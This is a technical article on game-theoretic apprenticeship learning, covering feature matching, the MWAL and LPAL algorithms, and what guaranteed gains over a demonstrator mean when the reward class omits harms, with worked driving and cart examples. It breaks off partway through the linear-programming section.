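# Beating the demonstrator in game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, and the risk from harms the reward class omits

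## Learning from a demonstrator when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by observing someone or something that already performs the task. The program has recordings of a demonstrator, such as a driver or a pilot, but no score to maximise. It must produce behaviour that would do well by whatever standard the demonstrator was trying to meet. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat "apprenticeship learning", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as three names for the same general framework. Most papers call the observed party the expert, but "demonstrator" is more cautious because the observed behaviour may be mediocre. The "apprentice" is the learner, or the behaviour it learns.

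Most methods aim only to equal the demonstrator, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* gives a method whose apprentice, under certain assumptions about what the unknown reward can depend on, does no worse than the demonstrator, up to a small error, and sometimes does much better. Their method improves on one that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had published a few years earlier. The older method is the place to start because it uses the same mathematics and shows why copying limits how well an apprentice can do.

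Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began from the difficulty of writing down a reward by hand. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, choice of lane and the frequency of lane changes. A reward function needs a number for every trade-off, and Abbeel and Ng admit that they could not set these numbers with confidence, although they drive competently. Naming what the reward depends on is much easier. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give this as one of the two observations behind the approach. The other is that demonstrations of good behaviour are often plentiful.

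### Driving as a decision problem

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a simulated highway, which serves as a running example here. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. Its *state* at any moment is its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. It has five *actions*. Three steer it into the left, middle or right lane, and two take it off the road to the left or right, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, describes a style of driving by giving the probability of each action in each state.

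A *reward function* R attaches a number to each state. Rewards that come later count for less: the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted total:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

If R were known, standard reinforcement learning could search for the policy with the highest value. In apprenticeship learning, the learner has everything in this description except R.

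Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k measured properties of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). These properties, the *features* φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s), each lie between 0 and 1. The simulator had fifteen features: five for the car's position (three lanes and two verges) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the lane. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps rewards between −1 and 1. The *reward class* is the set of all reward functions that fit this description, and the learner assumes that it contains the true one.

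The *feature expectations* of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the car follows that policy:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Syed and Schapire call the name somewhat misleading, and it is, because the quantity is a running total and can be far larger than 1. Its use comes from the fact that the weights are the same at every step and can come outside the sum. Put w·φ(s) in place of R(s) in the definition of value, take w out, and what remains is

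V(π) = w·μ(π).

Suppose there are only two features, "in the right lane" and "in a collision", with weights 0.2 and −0.8, and γ = 0.9. A driver who stays in the right lane forever and never crashes has feature expectations (10, 0), since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a value of 2. A driver who does the same but has one collision three steps in has feature expectations (10, 0.729) and a value of about 1.42. With the weights fixed, the value of a drive depends only on these two totals.

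### Matching the demonstrator's features

The apprentice does not know the weights, but it can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded trips. Abbeel and Ng's idea is to look for a policy whose feature expectations are nearly the same. Suppose that the apprentice's policy π̃ comes within a distance ε of μ_E. Then

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

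The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last step holds because a vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. The bound holds for every w in the class, so there is no need to identify the true w.

To reach such a policy the learner proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, among all vectors of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
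3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, work out its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

The loop produces a set of policies. The learner finds the weighted average of their feature expectations closest to μ_E and uses the weights as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each trip, which it follows throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds.

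They also prove that (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) · log(2k/δ) recorded trips are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With fifteen features, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on a scale where values run from −10 to 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 19,000 trips. This bound is very conservative. The highway experiments used a single two-minute drive by the demonstrator.

Step 2 resembles guessing the demonstrator's motives, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions explain any given behaviour, including the function that is zero everywhere. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong, because it depends on matching feature expectations and not on the recovered weights. They also assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward in the class,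 not that the demonstrator succeeds.

Syed and Schapire note that the apprentice will do almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly", because the guarantee bounds the absolute difference between their values. The apprentice's value cannot be more than ε below the demonstrator's or more than ε above it.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments show that an apprentice can reproduce both good and bad driving. They tested five driving styles demonstrated in a simulator. For the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the collision feature was 0.0000 in the demonstration and 0.0001 for the apprentice, and the right-lane feature was 0.598 and 0.604. Abbeel and Ng print six of the fifteen features, along with the weights behind the chosen policy, and the weighted sum of those six is 0.0214 for both demonstrator and apprentice. The "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible.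 Its collision feature was 0.1167 in the demonstration and 0.1332 for the apprentice, so the apprentice crashed slightly more than its teacher. This is successful imitation because hitting cars was the demonstrated aim. But if the demonstrator had been a clumsy driver trying to avoid other cars, the apprentice would have learned the clumsiness by the same method.

The ceiling is a little less strict than the inequality suggests, because it applies to the final mixture of policies, whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. The individual policies in the mixture need not match, and Abbeel and Ng allow a designer to pick one by eye, as they did for the highway. The designer might well pick something better than the demonstrator, but no theorem covers that improvement, which would come from the designer's judgement.

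### Copying everything, or copying a list

Feature matching is a loose sort of copying. To see how loose, it helps to have a complete record of what a policy does. The *occupancy measure* x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Syed and colleagues show that it determines the value under any reward function at all, as a plain sum:

V(π) = Σ R(s,a) x(s,a), over all states and actions.

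They also show that the occupancy measure determines the policy. Dividing x(s,a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a there. Two policies with the same occupancy measure are therefore the same in every state they reach.

Feature expectations compress this record. Each one is a sum of x(s,a) weighted by a single feature, so the highway demonstrator's behaviour is reduced to fifteen numbers, and different behaviours can share the same fifteen. For example, two drivers might each spend half their discounted time in the middle lane and half in the right lane, with the same distribution of gaps to other cars, while one changes lane once a minute and the other every few seconds. Abbeel and Ng name "not changing lanes too often" among the things that drivers care about, yet none of the fifteen features records a lane change. An apprentice could therefore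 match the steady driver on all fifteen and still change lanes every few seconds. The occupancy measures would distinguish the two drivers, because the one who changes lanes more often makes far more visits to pairs such as "middle lane, steer right".

An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's whole occupancy measure is guaranteed the same value as the demonstrator under every reward on states and actions, including one with an *omitted harm*, a harm that no listed feature represents. Matching only the features guarantees this only for rewards built from those features. The two kinds of matching are equivalent when every state-action pair has its own feature, and Syed and colleagues observe that the learner then knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others.

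Exact occupancy matching, the obvious choice for a cautious designer, is not feasible in large environments, as Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, so their estimated occupancy is zero, and an exact match would forbid the apprentice to visit them merely for lack of data. Ho and Ermon instead propose smoothly penalising differences between the apprentice's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. They also warn that a short feature list can make the reward class too restrictive to explain the demonstrator's behaviour, in which case the apprentice will generally not behave like the demonstrator. More recent work tries to learn the features from data. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) does this and reports good results, but notes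 that without privileged information one cannot generally ensure that the features can express the demonstrator's reward.

### Why anyone would want more than a copy

Human drivers are a good example of demonstrators one would rather not copy exactly, because an exact copy would reproduce their delays and errors. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds between perceiving a hazard and starting to brake or swerve. At the speed of Abbeel and Ng's simulated car, a driver would travel 31 to 38 metres in that time. Among crashes in which investigators traced the critical reason to a driver, the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2015), attributed about 41% to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions and 11% to poor execution.

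A competent demonstrator can give poor demonstrations because of the equipment. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that controls only some directions of movement at a time. Their demonstrations are slow and jerky only because of the joystick. On a pick-and-place task, plain imitation took 100 seconds, while a method that inferred progress towards the goal and could find shorter routes took 12 seconds.

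Machines can outperform human demonstrators in practice. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) reported helicopter controllers that often flew aerobatics better than the expert pilot they had learned from. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's own figures for a whole engineered system, and they don't test apprenticeship learning, but they make it hard to regard ordinary human driving as an upper limit.

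To improve on the demonstrator, a learner needs some information about what is good or bad beyond the recordings themselves. Li and colleagues assume that the task is to reach a goal and that progress can be measured from the state. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving and added a simple reward that penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. In simulation, this cut failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. Syed and Schapire fix in advance which direction of each feature is good, then choose the policy with the best worst-case gain over the demonstrator across all the weights that remain possible.

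Such a guarantee holds only for rewards in the assumed class. The demonstrator may have been avoiding a harm that the class omits, and the loss from no longer avoiding it may be unbounded. When does a guaranteed gain within the class justify departing from the demonstrator's behaviour?

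## Choosing features and signs, and what a guaranteed gain means

Syed and Schapire use the same kind of decision problem and the same recordings as Abbeel and Ng, and their reward is also a weighted sum of listed features. Abbeel and Ng let each weight be positive or negative, so their set-up doesn't specify in advance whether being in the right lane is good or bad. Syed and Schapire instead require the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, and they let the features range from −1 to 1. A designer who thinks collisions are bad therefore has to list them with a minus sign, or list "not in a collision" instead. This assumption of *known signs* means that, other things being equal, more of a listed feature is never worse.

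Their driving simulator had three features. The collision feature was 0 while the car touched another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three available speeds. Few people would dispute that a higher value of each is better. The hard part is deciding how many collisions a faster trip is worth, and the designer doesn't have to do that.

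### The worst case over the weights

The apprentice looks for the policy whose advantage over the demonstrator is largest when the weights are as unfavourable as possible:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E], where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_k = 1.

The number v* is the *guaranteed gain*. Syed and Schapire call it the game value because the formula describes a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. The apprentice picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. Using these worst-case weights gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true weights are.

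The inner minimum has a simple answer. Write dᵢ for the apprentice's lead over the demonstrator on feature i, that is, μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ. With nonnegative weights that add up to 1, w·d is a weighted average of these leads. A weighted average is never below its smallest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight sits there. So the objective becomes

v* = max over π of min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ],

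which is how Syed and colleagues write it. The apprentice makes its smallest lead as large as it can. If π* is a policy that achieves this, then V(π*) ≥ V(π_E) + v* for every reward in the class.

The guaranteed gain is never negative. The apprentice could copy the demonstrator, which would make every lead zero, so the best available policy does at least that well. Syed and Schapire needed a longer proof, because they search only over lotteries among deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state), while the demonstrator may act at random. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

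v* = min over w of [max over π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

Now the weights come first. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, and no demonstrator can beat it. So the bracket is at least zero for every w, and its minimum is too.

The value v* is positive exactly when some policy leads the demonstrator on every listed feature. If a policy does, its smallest lead is above zero, and v* is at least as large as that lead. Conversely, if v* is positive, the policy that achieves it leads on every feature. Being ahead on some features and level on the rest isn't enough, because the true reward might put all its weight on a feature where the two are level. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) describes Syed and Schapire's aim more loosely, as doing no worse on any feature and strictly better on at least one. Such a policy can't do worse than the demonstrator under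 any reward in the class, but its guaranteed gain may be zero.

The swapped formula also gives a second way to read v*. The bracket measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value if w is the true set of weights, so v* is the demonstrator's smallest shortfall across the class. If the demonstrator is optimal for even one reward in the class, v* is zero. A positive v* means that no reward in the class makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, but we can't tell from v* whether the demonstrator was making mistakes by every standard in the class or pursuing something that the class leaves out.

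### A cart with three routes

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a cart carries goods across a site and takes one route per run. The designer lists two features, speed and load, and assumes that more of each is better. Each run is a single decision, so there is no discounting and the feature expectations are plain averages.

| Route | Speed | Load | Demonstrator's share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
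| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 80% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% |

The demonstrator's average speed is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the average load is also 0.44.

Suppose the apprentice takes B in a share q of its runs and C in the rest. Its average speed is 0.3 + 0.6q and its average load is 0.9 − 0.6q. Raising q increases speed and reduces load, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at q = ½. Both averages are then 0.6, a lead of 0.16 on each feature.

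No policy can guarantee a gain above 0.16. Under equal weights, route A is worth 0.4 and routes B and C are worth 0.6 each, so any mixture of the three is worth at most 0.6. The demonstrator is worth 0.44 under the same weights, so the gain is at most 0.16. One policy guarantees that gain, so v* = 0.16.

The demonstrator takes route A four times out of five, although A isn't the best route under any weights in the class. Route A is worth 0.4 however the designer weighs speed against load, while the better of B and C is always worth at least 0.6. The demonstrator is therefore either wasteful by every standard in the class or avoiding the other routes for a reason not reflected in speed or load, such as a hazard on route B.

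The gain of 0.16 is also only an average. Every run is either a B run, with a load of 0.3, or a C run, with a speed of 0.3, so it falls below the demonstrator's average on one of the two features. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) object that the game-theoretic guarantee holds in expectation against the average demonstration, while a demonstrator may care about each run. They train a policy so that its individual runs come as close as possible to beating individual demonstrations on every cost feature by a margin. Landing a simulated lunar lander nearer the pad and with less spin than the demonstrator did is an improvement under any nonnegative weights, so this approach also needs known signs. The cart could not meet this stricter standard against a run on route A, because it carries less on route B and moves more slowly on route C.

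### Where the gain comes from

The demonstrations affect the objective only through μ_E, a fixed list of numbers that the objective subtracts. Nothing in the recordings shows that (0.6, 0.6) is better for the cart than (0.44, 0.44). The apprentice ranks (0.6, 0.6) higher because the designer declared that speed and load are good.

If the designer had instead decided that speed wears out the cart and load wears out the floor, and had listed both with minus signs, the same recordings would lead the apprentice to take route A every time. Its averages would be (0.4, 0.4) and its guaranteed gain 0.04. No policy could guarantee more, because A has the lowest cost of the three routes under equal weights. The two choices of signs therefore produce guarantees for opposite changes in the demonstrator's behaviour. Each guarantee holds for its own reward class, but we can't tell from the recordings which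 class is right.

Another check is to remove the demonstrator by setting μ_E to zero. Syed and Schapire show that their method still works and finds the policy with the best worst-case value, which for the cart is again half B and half C. In their driving simulator, the apprentice with no demonstrator and the apprentice whose demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and run onto the grass both drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. They conclude that when v* is positive, the policy "to some extent ignores the expert" and draws on the prior knowledge in the features.

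The demonstrations still influence how the apprentice balances the features. A different demonstrator, who uses A in 80% of runs and C in the other 20%, averages 0.38 for speed and 0.50 for load, which suggests more interest in load. The solution is now to use B in 40% of runs and C in 60%, which averages 0.54 for speed and 0.66 for load. The guaranteed gain is 0.16 again, but the apprentice now also favours load. If the demonstrator always used C, no gain could be guaranteed, because any other mixture would carry less load.

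### What a designer asserts by listing features

If the list has only one feature, its weight has to be 1, so the reward is fully specified and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, as Syed and colleagues point out. The demonstrator then has no effect on the policy the apprentice chooses. If the cart's designer listed only speed, the apprentice would take route B every time, and v* would be 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46.

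Adding load to the list brought that down to 0.16. Each new feature adds one more entry to the minimum that the apprentice is trying to raise, so v* can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. Deleting features therefore never lowers the guaranteed gain and often raises it. A large v* may reflect a poor demonstrator or a short list of features.

The other extreme is a list with one feature per state-action pair. Matching features then means matching occupancies, and the designer has asserted almost nothing. The guaranteed gain must be zero, even though every weight is still nonnegative, because any policy's discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy that visits one pair more often than the demonstrator must visit some other pair less often, so its smallest lead is negative, and only an exact match reaches zero. For the cart, the three features would be "took A", "took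 B" and "took C", and since the shares add up to 1, the only solution is 80%, 10% and 10%.

Real lists fall somewhere between these, and choosing one takes judgement. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, are less confident than Abbeel and Ng that this step is easy. They note that the theory takes the basic reward functions as given, but in practice someone has to determine them first, which they call "generally nontrivial". Their own method adds a different kind of prior knowledge, the designer's rough guess at the whole cost function, and penalizes the learner for moving away from it.

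Signs are easier to choose in some domains than others. Memarrast and colleagues apply the known-signs assumption to decisions about people, where the features are prediction error and three measures of unequal treatment between groups. Less of each is better almost by definition, but people disagree about how to trade them off, and the unknown weights represent those trade-offs. The sign for speed is harder to choose, because a positive sign means that faster is never worse. If the true reward rises up to the speed limit and then falls, the designer needs two features, one for speed up to the limit and one for minus the excess.

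The features' units also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) shows that rescaling features, for example by recording a car's speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, can change what the apprentice does. Suppose the cart's load sensor reports half the number for the same load. The demonstrator's averages become 0.44 and 0.22, and a lead in load counts for half as much in the minimum. The solution shifts from 50% B to about 41% B, and v* drops to about 0.107, even though the routes are the same. The units affect the size of v* but not whether it is positive, because a policy that leads on every feature does so on any scale. A guaranteed gain of 0.16 therefore means little until someone has said how much one unit of each feature is worth.

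### When the sign is uncertain

If the designer suspects that a feature matters but can't tell whether it should raise or lower the reward, Syed and Schapire advise listing it twice, once as it is and once negated. The reward can then rise or fall with that feature while the weights stay nonnegative. Doing this for every feature, and adding one feature that is always zero so that the original weights can total less than 1, recovers Abbeel and Ng's reward class but roughly doubles the list.

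It also forces v* to zero, and the argument covers any class that is *closed under negation*, meaning that it contains −r whenever it contains r. If a policy leads the demonstrator by d under some reward r in the class, its lead under −r is −d. At least one of these is zero or negative, so the policy's worst case over the class is at most zero. Copying the demonstrator achieves zero, so v* = 0. A policy that solves the game must have d = 0 for every r in the class, because otherwise it would do worse than the demonstrator under r or −r.

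Negating a single feature is enough to bring the total down to zero, but it restricts the apprentice only on that feature. Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the demonstrator exactly on it, and concludes that beating the demonstrator requires committing to the signs of some features.

Return to the cart, and suppose the designer is no longer sure that a heavier load is better. The features are now speed, load and minus load. The apprentice's average load must be exactly 0.44, and its average speed must be at least 0.44. The demonstrator's own mixture satisfies both conditions. So does a policy that takes B in 23 runs out of 30 and C in the other 7:

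- average load: (23 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9)/30 = 13.2/30 = 0.44
- average speed: (23 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.3)/30 = 22.8/30 = 0.76

The policy beats the demonstrator by 0.32 on speed and matches it on load. Its guaranteed gain is zero because the true reward might depend on load alone. If the true reward gives speed any weight, the policy does better than the demonstrator, and it does no worse under any reward in the class.

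An apprentice with a zero gain can therefore still behave differently from the demonstrator. Every mixture on the line between the demonstrator's shares and the 23-to-7 policy solves this game with the same v*, and the algorithm's tie-breaking rule determines which one the apprentice uses. A rule that favoured the highest speed would pick the 23-to-7 policy, under which the cart never uses route A and takes route B in 77% of runs instead of 10%. That is a larger move towards B than in the original game, where v* was 0.16, although someone who read only v* would expect a smaller one. The leads on the individual features and the change in how often each route is used are more informative than v*.

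Negating both features closes the gap in this example. Average speed and average load must both equal 0.44, and the shares must add up to 1, which gives three equations for three unknown shares. The only solution is the demonstrator's mixture.

| Listed features | v* | Policies that solve the game |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.46 | B always |
| Speed, load | 0.16 | Half B, half C |
| Speed, load, −load | 0 | Anything from the demonstrator's mixture to 23/30 B and 7/30 C |
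| Speed, load, −speed, −load | 0 | The demonstrator's mixture only |

The last row has a single solution because there are so few routes. If there were a fourth route, D, with speed 0.6 and load 0.6, a cart that took A in 80% of runs and D in 20% would also average (0.44, 0.44). It would then solve the fully negated game without ever using B or C. Negating every feature requires the apprentice to match only the demonstrator's feature expectations, which different policies can share, as the two highway drivers did.

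### Symmetric classes in adversarial imitation

Much of modern imitation learning has this symmetry built in. In *adversarial imitation*, the learner improves its policy while a second component searches a reward class for the reward that most favours the demonstrator over the learner. The best-known example is Ho and Ermon's GAIL. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) analyse such methods as games, assuming a reward class that is closed under negation. They find that the value of the game is zero whenever the demonstrator's policy is among those available to the learner, and they count GAIL among the algorithms that solve this game or a related one. The theory gives such a learner no guaranteed gain over the demonstrator, however much data and computation it has. The learner might still do better on the true task, but by luck or some influence outside the game.

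Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, give a geometric version of the contrast. They work with costs, so lower is better. If the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, the learner's worst-case excess cost equals the straight-line distance between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's. This distance can't be negative, so the learner can at best guarantee that it matches the demonstrator. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, the worst case is the largest excess on any single feature. This can be negative, and when it is, the learner is guaranteed a lower cost than the demonstrator under any such weights.

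A richer symmetric class keeps the learner closer to the demonstrator. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) shows that when the class contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, adversarial imitation amounts to minimising the total absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures.

A class can also be effectively symmetric when all its costs are nonnegative. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, centre their theory on the class of all cost functions with values between 0 and 1. If c is in this class, so is 1 − c. Over a fixed number of steps, every policy collects the same total from the constant 1, so switching from c to 1 − c reverses every comparison between policies, just as negation would, and the guaranteed gain is zero. For the signs to be known, the designer has to specify which situations are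 better than which others, and requiring costs to be nonnegative doesn't do that.

An adversarial learner doesn't have to use a symmetric class. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that their method converges quickly for convex reward classes with values between −1 and 1. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its rewards. Syed and Schapire's class is convex and one-sided, so a designer could use a similar class in adversarial training and keep a gain over the demonstrator possible.

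## Computing the policy by multiplicative weights or linear programming

The cart's game has only three routes, so it can be solved on paper. But the apprentice mixes deterministic policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. A 16-by-16 grid with four actions per square has 4^256 of them, about 10^154. The standard linear program for a zero-sum game has one variable for each of a player's options, so it would be too large to solve on this grid. Syed and Schapire avoided the problem with an algorithm that handles one policy per round. A year later, Syed and colleagues found a linear program that needs only one variable per state-action pair plus one for the gain, or 1,025 variables on the same grid.

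### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), adapts a method that Yoav Freund and Schapire had published for very large games. The designer fixes the number of rounds, T, in advance. In each round, the imaginary opponent sets the weights, the apprentice responds with the best policy for them, and the opponent then moves weight away from the features on which that policy did well.

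1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ̂_E, from the recordings, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number a little below 1.
2. Give each of the k features a score Wᵢ = 1.
3. Divide the scores by their sum to get the weights w.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), using any standard method for known rewards.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, μ.
6. For each feature, rescale the apprentice's lead to Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, and multiply Wᵢ by β to the power Gᵢ.
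7. Go back to step 3 until T rounds are complete.
8. Return a mixture that gives each of the T policies probability 1/T.

The rescaling in step 6 keeps Gᵢ between 0 and 1. A feature's discounted total lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so a lead multiplied by 1 − γ lies between −2 and 2. Because β is below 1, a larger lead shrinks a feature's score more. The added 2 shrinks every score by the same factor, which cancels in step 3.

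Syed and colleagues later published a simpler update, which raises β to the power of the unscaled lead. With γ = 0.9, the exponents then differ between features by 40 times as much, so the weights change much more in each round. Syed and Schapire state their theorem for the rescaled form, which is safer to implement.

### Two rounds with the cart

The cart makes one decision per run, so γ = 0 and the feature expectations are the plain averages used before: (0.4, 0.4) for route A, (0.9, 0.3) for B, (0.3, 0.9) for C and (0.44, 0.44) for the demonstrator. With two features and T = 100, β is about 0.895.

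The weights start at ½ each. Route A is then worth 0.4, while B and C tie at 0.6. Suppose the algorithm chooses B, which leads the demonstrator by 0.46 on speed and trails by 0.14 on load. The rescaled leads are 2.46/4 = 0.615 and 1.86/4 = 0.465. The score for speed falls to 0.895^0.615 ≈ 0.934 and the score for load to 0.895^0.465 ≈ 0.950. Dividing each score by their sum gives new weights of about 0.496 for speed and 0.504 for load.

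After that small shift, B is worth 0.597 and C is worth 0.603, so C is the better route in the second round. Route C trails by 0.14 on speed and leads by 0.46 on load, so the second update reverses the first and returns the weights to ½ each.

| Round | Weight on speed | Weight on load | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | B (tied with C) |
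| 2 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.400 | 0.597 | 0.603 | C |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | B (tied with C) |

The pattern repeats, and after 100 rounds the mixture is half B and half C, with the full gain of 0.16. The algorithm picks an extreme route in each round, so the balance comes from how often it switches.

The demonstrator's averages determine the ratio of B rounds to C rounds. With the other demonstrator, who averages 0.38 for speed and 0.50 for load, a round of B widens the gap between the two leads by 0.72, and a round of C narrows it by 0.48. The algorithm therefore needs three rounds of C for every two of B to keep the weights level, which gives the mixture of 40% B and 60% C.

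### What the theorem guarantees

Let ψ be the mixture that MWAL returns. Syed and Schapire prove that

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of rounds T and the number of recorded trips m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is what remains of the error allowance after four kinds of approximation:

ε′ ≤ [ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ))]/3.

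- ε_F is the largest error in the feature expectations computed in step 5.
- ε_P is how far each round's policy may fall short of the best one in step 4.
- ε_H allows for recordings that stop after H steps, where H is at least (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))). With γ = 0.9, recordings of 70 steps bring ε_H down to 0.01.
- ε_R is the representation error, the gap between the true reward and the best approximation in the class. More rounds or recordings don't reduce it.

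The proof is short in the form that Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, give it. Write w_t and π_t for the weights and policy in round t. Leaving estimation errors aside,

v* ≤ average over t of [w_t·μ(π_t) − w_t·μ_E] ≤ min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E] + regret.

The first inequality holds because π_t is the best policy for w_t, and v* is the smallest margin the best policy can have under any weights. The second holds because the multiplicative update keeps the average margin over the run almost as low as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight would. The difference, called the *regret*, shrinks in proportion to √(ln k)/((1 − γ)√T). The last minimum is the mixture's worst-case gain, so that gain is close to v*.

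For a driving problem with three features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and an allowance of ε = 1, the theorem requires about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 trips if the other errors are zero. If ε_F, ε_P and ε_H are each 0.1, together they use up half the allowance, and both requirements quadruple. If the errors add up to more than ε, no number of rounds is enough. The number of features has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm. Going from 15 features to 30 raises the rounds from about 11,000 to 13,800, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features. Syed and Schapire's bound on trips is lower than Abbeel and Ng's, but Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis would also lower the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

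These worst-case figures can be loose, as the cart shows. For T = 100 the theorem bounds the error at about 0.53, which guarantees only that the apprentice is no more than 0.37 below the demonstrator. The apprentice is actually 0.16 above. The theorem would need about 1,100 rounds to guarantee that the apprentice does at least as well as the demonstrator.

A designer can do better by checking two bounds on v* during the run. The smallest lead of the mixture built so far is a lower bound, and the margin w_t·μ(π_t) − w_t·μ_E in any round is an upper bound. For the cart, the first round gives an upper bound of 0.16 and the second raises the mixture's smallest lead to 0.16, so the algorithm could stop after two rounds. Both bounds are only as accurate as the estimate of μ_E.

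### The same game as a linear program

Syed and colleagues' method, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), replaces the rounds with a single optimisation. Its unknowns are the apprentice's occupancy measure x(s,a) and a number g for the gain:

maximise g, subject to

- g ≤ Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ for every feature i
- Σ over a of x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ over s′, a′ of x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′) for every state s
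- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The first line requires the apprentice to lead by at least g on every feature, so maximising g makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

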